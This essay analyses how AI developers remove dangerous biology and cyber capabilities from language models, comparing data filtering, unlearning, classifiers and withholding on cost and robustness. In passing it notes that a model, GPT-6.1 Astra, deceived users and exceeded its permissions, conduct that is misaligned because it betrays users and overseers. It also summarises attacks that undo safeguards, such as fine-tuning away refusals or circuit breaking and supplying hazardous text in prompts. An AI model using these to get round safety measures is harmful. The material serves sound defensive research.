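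Anthropic's sales suggest what such a delay could cost. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, with $11.6 billion of it in the second quarter, more than double the first quarter's revenue. In the third quarter, revenue rose by only 45%, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, connects the slowdown to a period when the company's models were weaker in practice than its rivals'. He also mentions customers' objections to its data retention rules and seasonal business as possible factors, so it is unknown how much of the slowdown was due to the models.

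A company in that position earns about $5.6 billion a month, and it would keep most of this during a delay because its older models would stay on sale. Seven months of revenue at that rate is $39 billion. Losing 1.3% of that as customers left for better models would equal the low estimate of the computing cost for a run the size of Grok 4's, and losing 3.3% would equal the high estimate. The delay would therefore probably cost a successful developer more than the computing, though a laboratory that gives its models away has no such revenue to lose.

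Unlearning and guarding compare well on these figures and cause little delay. A developer under commercial pressure would therefore rather build another classifier than retrain the model from scratch, although these advantages do not make either remedy safer.

### Filtering the next model instead

If retraining takes so long that the model is outdated by the time it is released again, the developer may do better to leave the old model as it is and filter the training data for the successor it was going to train anyway. On the common scale, repeating the last run takes about 101 units, including the filtering, while filtering the data for a new run of the same size adds less than one.

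Technical progress strengthens this argument. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year, while a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power each year. A developer who used current methods instead of repeating the old recipe could therefore match the old model for 100 ÷ (3 × 1.35), or about 25 units, after a year, and about 50 after six months. Epoch also judges that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods would do better.

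However, timing is a serious problem for this argument. Leading developers prepare several models at once, so when one fails its hazard test, the data for the next may already be fixed or its pretraining under way. A filter added partway through pretraining is much less effective. A developer who starts building a filter only after a failed test could therefore be too late for the next model and have to wait for the one after it.

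The next release may also reuse the old base model, which still contains the hazardous knowledge. OpenAI, for example, planned to reuse its base for later versions of GPT-6. Filtering would then have to wait for the next base model, which could be a year or more away.

Until the filtered successor is ready, a developer that runs the dangerous model on its own servers can guard it. The weakness of those safeguards matters less when they have to hold for months instead of years. A developer that planned to publish the weights can't use guarding, so it has to withhold the model until then. It might still choose to wait for the successor, because a retrained version would take about as long and be less capable.

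A poor filter could lose part of the benefit of filtering or damage useful abilities, and a developer filtering a frontier run for the first time would learn this only after training. Trial runs on small models reduce that risk at little cost. O'Brien and colleagues' whole pretraining budget of $476,000 was about 0.1% of the low cost estimate for Grok 4, so a frontier developer could compare a dozen filters before choosing one. The trials would not show whether a much larger model could learn the subject from text the filter missed.

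The case for retraining is stronger for small models. A university or company that finds its 6.9-billion-weight model contains too much information about viruses can filter the data in two days and retrain in five, for less than $40,000. It has little reason to wait for a successor or to rely on unlearning that an attacker can undo for a few dollars.

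## Which hazards and which attackers each remedy can stop

Unlearning takes little time and almost no money, but it doesn't help if an attacker can undo it in minutes or if it removes the wrong thing. How robust a remedy needs to be depends on what makes the model dangerous and on who can change its weights. The danger may come from specific information in the model, such as how to grow a particular virus. It may come from a general skill, such as programming or planning, that is as useful for attacks as for honest work. Or it may come from a tendency to behave badly, for example by abusing or deceiving users, regardless of what information the model contains.

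### Facts that a user can supply

A model trained on filtered data can't recall facts it never read, but it can still read them in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues measured this with an open-book test. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions about 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the WMDP forget set. Each question had to be one that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The researchers then tested their models without the abstracts (closed book) and with them in the prompt (open book).

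The filtered models scored near chance on closed-book questions, but only slightly below the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The remaining gap may perhaps exist because a model answers best when it can combine the abstract with what it already knows. Circuit breaking kept the filtered models from using the abstracts, but no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning followed by an open-book prompt. The test somewhat favoured the attacker because it always supplied the right abstract, whereas a real search also returns irrelevant and contradictory pages.

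O'Brien and colleagues add that a model with a search tool may give an attacker little extra help, because the attacker could use the same tool without the model. That is a fair point about finding a page, but a novice may also need help understanding it and noticing mistakes. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to do as well as possible on tests of dangerous biology. Most of its improvement came from removing its refusals and letting it browse the web, but they did not measure how much the model would help a novice who already had an ordinary search engine.

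A developer who hosts a model could use this weakness to its advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering hazardous biology out of the weights and keeping it in a separate database that the model can search only for trusted users. Virologists could then get help from the same weights that serve the public. An ordinary user who jailbroke the model would still have to find the hazardous papers elsewhere, and the developer could revoke a trusted user's access immediately.

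This is only a proposal, and the open-book test is the nearest thing to evidence for it. The developer would have to turn off circuit breaking for trusted users, or the model couldn't use what it retrieved from the database. The database would also be much easier to steal than the weights. The WMDP biology papers come to about 150 million tokens, or less than a gigabyte of text, so a limit on outgoing data that slows the theft of a much larger weights file would barely delay the theft of the database. A database helps only with hazards that someone can write down as facts.

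### Tendencies that need no special knowledge

Filtering has a worse record against toxic and generally harmful text. Maini and colleagues and, separately, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on data filtered to remove much of that text, then gave them safety training. In both studies, the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack with prompts than unfiltered models that had also received safety training. Both teams suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to resist it.

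O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on the models that Maini and colleagues trained. The filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and attackers could still mislead the filtered versions with a series of examples in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on hazardous science because the knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. Suppose a laboratory procedure has ten settings, each with five plausible values. A model that has never read the procedure has one chance in 5¹⁰, or about ten million, of guessing them all. An insult doesn't require such precision, and a model can assemble one from words that occur throughout ordinary text, which a filter can't remove. This explanation is a hypothesis that fits the results so far.

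Rathi and Radford point out that their medical models could learn to refuse by detecting unfamiliar words, but a model trained without toxic text has still encountered most of the words in it, so it has to classify a new text by how it uses them. Simple classifiers using the models' activations could identify medical words almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the gap was smaller in larger models.

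A developer whose model deceives users or exceeds its permissions, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, therefore has little reason to expect that filtering descriptions of deception out of the training data would help. Filtering might also make the model worse at recognizing deception. These conclusions extrapolate from toxic language, a much simpler problem. Rathi and Radford also mention earlier work that labels toxic text in the training data, so that a model can learn from it while keeping it separate from other text.

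### Whether anyone can remove hacking skill

Hacking skill overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, and experiments on removing it have mostly tested models by asking them questions. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) turned the WMDP cyber texts into questions and answers, then trained a model to do badly on the offensive questions and well on general computing. Scores on the offensive questions fell sharply, while scores on general computing and MMLU changed little. This separated the two kinds of knowledge more cleanly than Li and colleagues did with CUT, which also damaged knowledge of computer security. But the test did not require the model to carry out an attack.

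A forget set closer to practical hacking may do more damage. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) found that one based on CTFTime, a website about hacking competitions, caused a large drop in general capabilities. Forget sets written by a language model did about as well as the expert-curated ones from WMDP, so the problem was probably the choice of text. Accounts of hacking competitions contain a lot of ordinary programming, and a model may lose some of that when it unlearns them.

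No published experiment appears to have filtered cybersecurity text from the pretraining data of a model capable enough to carry out serious attacks. Roland and colleagues came closest with their separate cybersecurity module, but their models were too small to have much hacking skill, so the result mainly concerns knowledge rather than skill.

Evidence from commercial models suggests that hacking skill can appear without much targeted training. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, and the model's skill came from its training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. Anthropic deliberately avoided training Claude Opus 5 on cyber tasks, but says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that the model still improved substantially at them as it became more capable in general. The company gives a similar explanation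 for Claude Sonnet 5's cyber skill. However, leaving out practice tasks is a weaker measure than filtering the pretraining data, and the Opus 5 announcement doesn't mention filtering out cybersecurity text.

Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test measures how well a model finds software flaws and then exploits them with little human guidance. Quartz (2026) reports that Opus 5 found flaws 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Claude Mythos 5, but produced working exploits for only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. The two models are comparable on many other tests, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. A developer might therefore be able to limit a model's skill at exploiting flaws without removing its skill at finding them, an ability defenders need. The evidence for this is thin, because the two models may differ in many other ways and Mythos Preview became good at exploiting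 flaws without security training.

Anthropic has also tried to limit cyber skill directly. The technology site ITPro quotes the company as saying that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" while training Claude Opus 4.7. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, reads the model's published tests as showing about the same cyber ability as Opus 4.6, although the model was more capable overall. The effort may have worked, but confirming this would require comparing the model with a version trained without it.

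Deployment safeguards can separate attack from defence more finely because they act on what a user is trying to do. Opus 5's classifiers let users look for flaws in source code but block writing exploits and searching for them in compiled programs, which Anthropic says attackers do more often. Anthropic expects these classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. An attacker can still look for flaws in open-source software, but the developer can tighten the rule without retraining the model.

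Biology may come to resemble cybersecurity in this respect. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss was very good at written biology questions but worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Anthropic expects the most substantial biological risks to come from long, autonomous research tasks, on which Opus 5 still has important limitations. O'Brien and colleagues tested only factual questions. If the main danger becomes a model's ability to run a research project, filtering out facts will reduce that danger less, especially if the model can look up the missing facts.

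### Closed services, fine-tuning services and stolen weights

Users of a closed service control only their prompts and whatever documents or tools the service accepts, so every remedy gives some protection. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models did better on average than circuit-broken ones against automatically optimized prompts, but worse against prompts with 16 worked examples. Models with both defences also resisted the worked examples.

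A fine-tuning service gives customers indirect control over the weights. The customer sends training text, and the developer trains and runs a private version of the model for them. The closest test is the fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which undid circuit breaking but not filtering. That result suggests that a customer could remove circuit breaking with text that no check would flag.

Unlike a developer that publishes the weights, the developer of such a service can still repeat the hazard tests on each customer's version and keep its classifiers running. The classifiers should help against the attack that defeated every defence in the open-book test, because the customer would have to put hazardous text in a prompt, where a classifier could detect it. Nobody appears to have tested the full combination on a commercial service.

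Someone who steals a model's weights can alter them as freely as someone who downloads an open-weight model, so the technical results for open weights also apply to stolen ones. Anyone can download a published model, but stealing a well-protected one probably takes a skilled criminal group, an insider or a state. Such a thief may also have the specialists and money for a long fine-tuning run, so the delay from filtering matters less. Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological risks from Opus 5 include controls against weight theft. For a closed model, preventing theft probably does more good than making the weights hard to alter.

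### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained the larger version of gpt-oss to stop refusing and to do as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They compared the resulting model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High capability, and with other companies' open-weight models.

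Wallace and colleagues removed nearly all of the model's refusals without reducing its general ability. The altered model still did worse than o3 overall, though in biology it matched or slightly outperformed the best open-weight models. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that it had not reached High capability in biology or cybersecurity, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing the original model would add little to the existing danger, and this contributed to the decision to release it.

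They also warn against relying too heavily on such comparisons. If each developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, open-weight models can gradually reach High or Critical capability. The reassuring result also depended on the model's abilities at the time. The same attack on an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical, would start from a far more dangerous model.

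Extra cybersecurity training barely helped gpt-oss. Most of its failures were general, such as poor time management, poor tool use and abandoning promising ideas too soon. Developers who make a model better at finishing ordinary work will probably fix these weaknesses too. This is another reason to doubt that filtering hacking texts out of the training data would contain the danger for long.

OpenAI had also limited the biology in the model's training data by filtering out hazardous text and roughly halving the amount of data from several biology collections. The altered gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made the same reduction. The comparison tests the halving, not the removal of hazardous text, and half a collection still leaves the model plenty to learn from, so the result is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues'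 finding that filtering works.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might do better by training the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own filtered models in a similar way, so OpenAI's test may not have reached the worst case.

### Whether attackers can find enough data

O'Brien and colleagues describe their filtered models as resistant to tampering but not tamper-proof. They expect an attacker with enough good text to succeed eventually, and hope the models are resistant enough to stop attackers who lack that text. Running an attack for longer than the 10,000 steps they tested would cost little, so the protection depends on how hard the text is to find.

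OpenAI's experience gives some support to the argument made by O'Brien and colleagues. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI describe their training data as fairly small and incomplete, and say that assembling some of it probably took more expertise than a novice would have. Hazardous material should be harder to gather than the fairly harmless papers in WMDP. But O'Brien and colleagues concede that nobody understands well how the effort of gathering such material relates to the damage it can do.

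An attacker who has the right papers may not need to train the model on them. The open-book test suggests that giving a filtered model the relevant passage is often enough, with fine-tuning needed only if the developer has added circuit breaking. Resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning mainly matters against an attacker who wants the knowledge in the weights, perhaps because no single document contains the answer.

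Scarcity of training data probably protects less in cybersecurity. *RedSage* (2026), which presents a language model for security work, assembled about 47 billion tokens from security-related web pages and some general educational text. That is roughly 150 times as much as O'Brien and colleagues used in their largest attack, though the comparison is only suggestive because much of the text is presumably harmless or defensive. A computer can also check the answers to hacking exercises, so an attacker can train a model on them without paying experts to grade the results.

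### The remedies compared

In the table, "tested" means an experiment or a documented case supports the entry, "inferred" means the entry follows from related evidence, and "unknown" means there is too little evidence to say. Many of the tests used small models. Withholding means the developer keeps the model for internal use.

| Hazard and attacker | Retraining on filtered data | Unlearning | Unlearning and partial retraining | Guarding | Withholding |
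|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, user with prompts only | Works unless the prompt contains the facts (tested) | Works against simple attacks, weaker against tailored ones (tested) | Similar to unlearning (inferred) | Stops most attacks (tested) | Works (inferred) |
| Hacking skill, user with prompts only | Unknown | Lowers scores on questions (tested), effect on skill unknown | Lowers scores on questions (tested), effect on skill unknown | Stops most requests (tested) | Works (inferred) |
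| Tendency to behave badly | Mixed results for toxicity (tested), unknown for deception | Unknown | Unknown | Catches some cases (tested) | Harm inside and outside the company remains possible (tested) |
| Facts, customer of a fine-tuning service | Survives harmless fine-tuning (tested) | Fails after harmless fine-tuning (tested) | Better than unlearning (inferred) | Helps if classifiers stay on (inferred) | Works (inferred) |
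| Facts, thief with the weights | Slows the thief (inferred) | Fails (inferred) | Slows the thief somewhat (inferred) | Fails (inferred) | Fails (inferred) |
| Facts, published weights | Slows fine-tuning, fails if the prompt contains the facts (tested) | Fails (tested) | Slows fine-tuning in small models (tested) | Refusals fail (tested) | Works if the weights stay private (inferred) |
| Hacking skill, published weights | Unknown | Fails (inferred) | Unknown | Fails (inferred) | Works if the weights stay private (inferred) |

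## When filtering before training is worth its cost

A developer must decide whether to filter the pretraining data before knowing whether the finished model would fail its hazard test. Filtering has a small, certain cost, while skipping it may lead to a much larger cost later or to none.

### The break-even condition

Let F be the cost of filtering and L the value of the useful capability that the model loses because of it. Let p be the chance that a model trained on unfiltered data crosses the hazard threshold, e the chance that filtering would prevent the crossing, and R the cost of the cheapest adequate remedy afterwards. A developer who doesn't filter expects to pay p × R. One who filters pays F + L for certain and still needs the remedy if the filter fails, for an expected total of F + L + p(1 − e)R. Filtering is therefore cheaper when

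F + L < p × e × R.

On a scale where training is 100 units, F is 0.83 for the most compute-intensive filter that O'Brien and colleagues ran. Assume that L is 2 and that the filter always works, so e is 1. If retraining is the only adequate remedy, R is 100 for the new run plus an assumed 50 for the delay, and filtering is worthwhile when p is above (0.83 + 2) ÷ 150, or about 2%. If safeguards would be adequate, with R assumed to be 5, p has to be above 2.83 ÷ 5, or about 57%.

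Real cases can fall between these two. Anthropic, for example, held Mythos back for about four months. If a seven-month delay costs 50 units, a four-month delay costs about 29, which brings R to 34 and the break-even p to about 8%. The table gives the break-even p for other values of L and e. "Never" means that filtering would cost more than it saves even if the unfiltered model were certain to cross the threshold.

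| L | e | Only retraining will do (R = 150) | Safeguards after four months (R = 34) | Safeguards ready (R = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6% | 2% | 17% |
| 2 | 1 | 2% | 8% | 57% |
| 5 | 1 | 4% | 17% | Never |
| 10 | 1 | 7% | 32% | Never |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1% | 5% | 33% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4% | 17% | Never |
| 10 | 0.5 | 14% | 64% | Never |

Halving e doubles the break-even p, and raising L from 2 to 10 roughly quadruples it. If the later remedy is safeguards that are ready, instead of retraining, the break-even p is 30 times higher. The decision therefore depends mainly on which later remedy would be adequate, which in turn depends on whether the developer plans to publish the weights. Deployment safeguards can't protect published weights, so a developer whose model fails the test would have to retrain it or give up the release. Filtering is then worth its cost even if a failed test is unlikely.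 A company that sells access to a closed model and already runs classifiers may be able to cover one more hazard for less than 2.83 units, in which case filtering isn't justified on cost alone.

That calculation leaves out the harm done when safeguards fail. Suppose the training run costs $1 billion, so that one unit is $10 million, and that guarding the model instead of filtering its data adds a 1% chance of an attack that does $10 billion of damage. The added expected damage is $100 million, or 10 units, which raises R from 5 to 15 and lowers the break-even p from 57% to 19%. The 1% is invented, but safeguards do have gaps. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes one that lasted 11 months.

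The assumed L of 2 is also uncertain. For the same $1 billion run, it equals $20 million. Anthropic earned $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026, and for a company earning that much, $20 million is about 0.03% of a year's revenue. If filtering reduced revenue by 0.5% instead, L would be about 34, and the break-even p would be 23% even when retraining is the only adequate remedy. However, a delay could also cost such a company far more than 50 units, which would lower the break-even p.

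### What the developer gives up by filtering first

The loss in capability would mostly affect biologists, chemists and doctors. Chen and colleagues observed that an overly aggressive filter mainly damaged the model's abilities in chemistry and biology. An Anthropic employee who works on preventing misuse has said publicly that the company looked into filtering out text about chemical and biological weapons and decided against it. Removing only the text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect on the model's abilities in those fields. Removing enough to make the model unhelpful with weapons would probably have meant cutting a very broad range of biology and chemistry, and the harm to science might have exceeded the gain in safety. The employee also argued that classifiers are much easier than filtering to adapt to new attacks.

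By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' filter worked with little or no loss of general knowledge. This may be partly because, in their weak filter, they replaced the documents removed from mid-training with others that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier then approved, so the model still saw about as much science. They and Anthropic may also have measured different things, since O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, while a company facing a threshold decision cares about help over a long project, with search tools available. Anthropic's public account gives no scores and doesn't describe the filter, so outsiders can't tell whether a better one would have worked.

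A large filtered model could cross a hazard threshold even while trailing its unfiltered counterpart by a wide margin, because the threshold is an absolute level. Roland and colleagues found that filtered models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size as both grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. But they caution that the larger filtered models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* adds that models which learn more from each example may need more extensive filtering. The developer would then face a lower e, a higher L, or both.

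Search tools also lower e. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien (2026) says he has changed his mind about his 2025 paper's argument that an attacker who can search the web gains little from a model that does the same. He can code, yet AI agents that automate his experiments help him enormously. He now worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering and that companies treat it as a robust solution. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't hold up as models become more capable, and that open-weight developers should invest in techniques that also stop a model from reasoning about hazardous text in its prompt.

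Filtering a closed model's training data can add protection even if the developer must also monitor what the model looks up, though a sceptic could argue that the same monitoring would protect an unfiltered model. An attacker has to supply the filtered model with hazardous text, which a classifier can catch. Monitoring can't replace filtering for open-weight models, because nobody is monitoring them.

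Filters are also slow to improve, because testing each revision takes a new training run. A developer can revise a classifier while the model stays in use. A filter also covers only the subjects someone thought to list. If half the chance of a failed test comes from hazards nobody foresaw, e can't be above 0.5, however accurate the filter is. A virology filter would not have prevented the deception that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

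Most of these objections also apply to retraining after a failed test. If a filter would not have kept the first model below the threshold, it probably won't keep the second below it, unless the failed test showed how to improve the filter. So a developer who plans to rely on retraining is already assuming that e is high.

### When the crossing itself is in doubt

The break-even condition assumes the developer can observe a crossing. The closest anyone has come to measuring one directly in biology is a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence.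 Of the participants, 77, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With nine successes in total, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on this measure. The group with the models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without them (P = 0.059). People with the models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. But the models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

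In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have slightly reduced people's chances or more than doubled them. Anthropic and OpenAI had added stronger safeguards to models of the same generation because they could not rule out significant help to novices. The trial, with 153 people in a real laboratory, did not settle whether the models give such help.

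The result is weak evidence about today's models, which are considerably more capable. Repeating the trial would take another eight weeks, longer than a leading model has typically stayed on top. A developer will often have to act before it has such evidence, which favours remedies it can reverse.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a judged crossing is real. Retraining immediately costs 150 units. If the developer instead guards the model for 5 units and retrains only if better evidence confirms the danger, the expected cost is 5 + 0.3 × 150 = 50 units. A developer that planned to publish the weights would have to withhold the model during a two-month trial instead of guarding it. Withholding costs about 14 units on the same assumptions, which raises the expected cost to 59. Both totals assume that the evidence settles the question and that nobody steals or misuses the model in the meantime.

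Filtering before training is easier to reverse than retraining. If the hazard turns out to be overstated, the developer can teach the filtered model the missing subject, whereas unlearning has not reliably removed subjects from unfiltered models. Two hedges are meant to take advantage of this difference.

### Labelling the data in advance

A developer could use the filter to flag documents before training but leave them in the data. If the model later fails its test, the developer already has the list of documents to remove. Labelling uses about 0.83 units and takes nothing away from the model.

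Labelling the data early saves little on its own. The developer would have to pay for labelling before retraining anyway, so the extra expected cost of doing it early is (1 − p) × 0.83. If early labelling saves a day and a half out of seven months, that time is worth about 0.35 units, and labelling early is worthwhile only if p is above 70%. If building and checking a new filter would take a month, the saving is about 7 units, and labelling early is worthwhile if p is above 11%. In either case, the rerun still costs 100 units.

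The labels are more useful if the developer uses them to decide when the model sees the flagged text. The developer could hold that text back until mid-training and save a checkpoint just before then. If the model later failed a test, the developer would repeat only mid-training and post-training. If mid-training took 9 units of compute and three weeks, R would fall from 150 to about 14. Post-training would add to this, but the total would still be far lower than for starting again.

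Retraining on filtered data would still include any dangerous text that the labels missed. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of their training data, the filtered models did about as well on the subjects the filter was meant to remove as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through its training. Models built with their separate modules, which can absorb unlabelled text, did about as well as an unfiltered model 60% of the way through.

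### A filtered model beside a restricted one

The other hedge is to offer the public a filtered model and give vetted users a second model that has the missing knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with a fixed set of capabilities, and says that training two frontier models separately would be prohibitively expensive.

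Model branching avoids most of that expense. The developer trains one base model on filtered data, copies it, and continues training the copy on the removed text. Roland and colleagues tested this on virology and the three other subjects they had used for their modules. They trained the base on 16 billion tokens of general text, then a branch on each subject with about 40 million tokens, mixing in general text to preserve what the base had learned. The branches closely matched models trained separately on filtered data, and all of them together took no more compute than one ordinary run.

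Full copies are inconvenient to serve, especially if few people use them. The researchers also tried LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that share one base model. These worked about as well one at a time, but performance fell when several were on together. The researchers' own modules combined without this loss, so a single training run with four modules gave 16 possible configurations. The test was also easy for the adapters, because each had little text to learn.

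If filtering loses 10 units of value and a restricted branch recovers 8 of them at an extra cost of 3, the total cost of filtering falls from 10.83 to 5.83. The break-even p for a developer who would otherwise have to retrain then drops from 7% to 4%. The branch recovers that much only if the people who need the knowledge are few and easy to identify. That may be true of advanced virology, but it is less true of medicine, where a student or a doctor in a small clinic might never apply for access, and still less true of programming.

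The restricted model is as dangerous as an unfiltered one, so the developer still has to guard it and protect its weights, though the developer has far fewer users to watch. Roland and colleagues don't know whether post-training would weaken the separation between subjects. Anthropic has not used the modules in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

### What developers say they filter

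Most frontier laboratories do some basic filtering for safety, according to Rathi and Radford, who cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) notes that OpenAI filtered the data for gpt-oss and has hinted at some filtering for GPT-4o, a closed model. Stella Biderman, who worked on the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, told the magazine that the companies could certainly afford thorough filtering but are "incredibly secretive" about what they do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) emphasizes alignment, sandboxing and monitoring, though the company may still filter its training data without counting this among its main protections.

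Developers of specialized biology models are more open. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, animals and plants. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. Both models have open weights. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) says that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights. Its own tests on protein models found filtering effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", which weakens that justification.

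The most specific recent claim about a large general model comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. The company found cybersecurity text and vulnerability-research tasks in the mid-training data and reinforcement-learning environments of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and removed them from both while keeping general programming, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* adds that nobody has independently verified the results and that the filtered model still outperformed its predecessor.

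Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a weaker goal than keeping a model below a fixed hazard threshold. A filter that leaves nine tenths of the score intact would keep a model below such a threshold only if the unfiltered model were just above it. So e may be low for hacking, at least when the developer filters only the later stages of training.

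Chinese developers also have a new reason to expect a high R. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and that Alibaba launched its latest Qwen model without publishing the weights. If the ban takes effect, a developer whose open-weight model fails a cyber test could lose its foreign market as well as having to pay for retraining.
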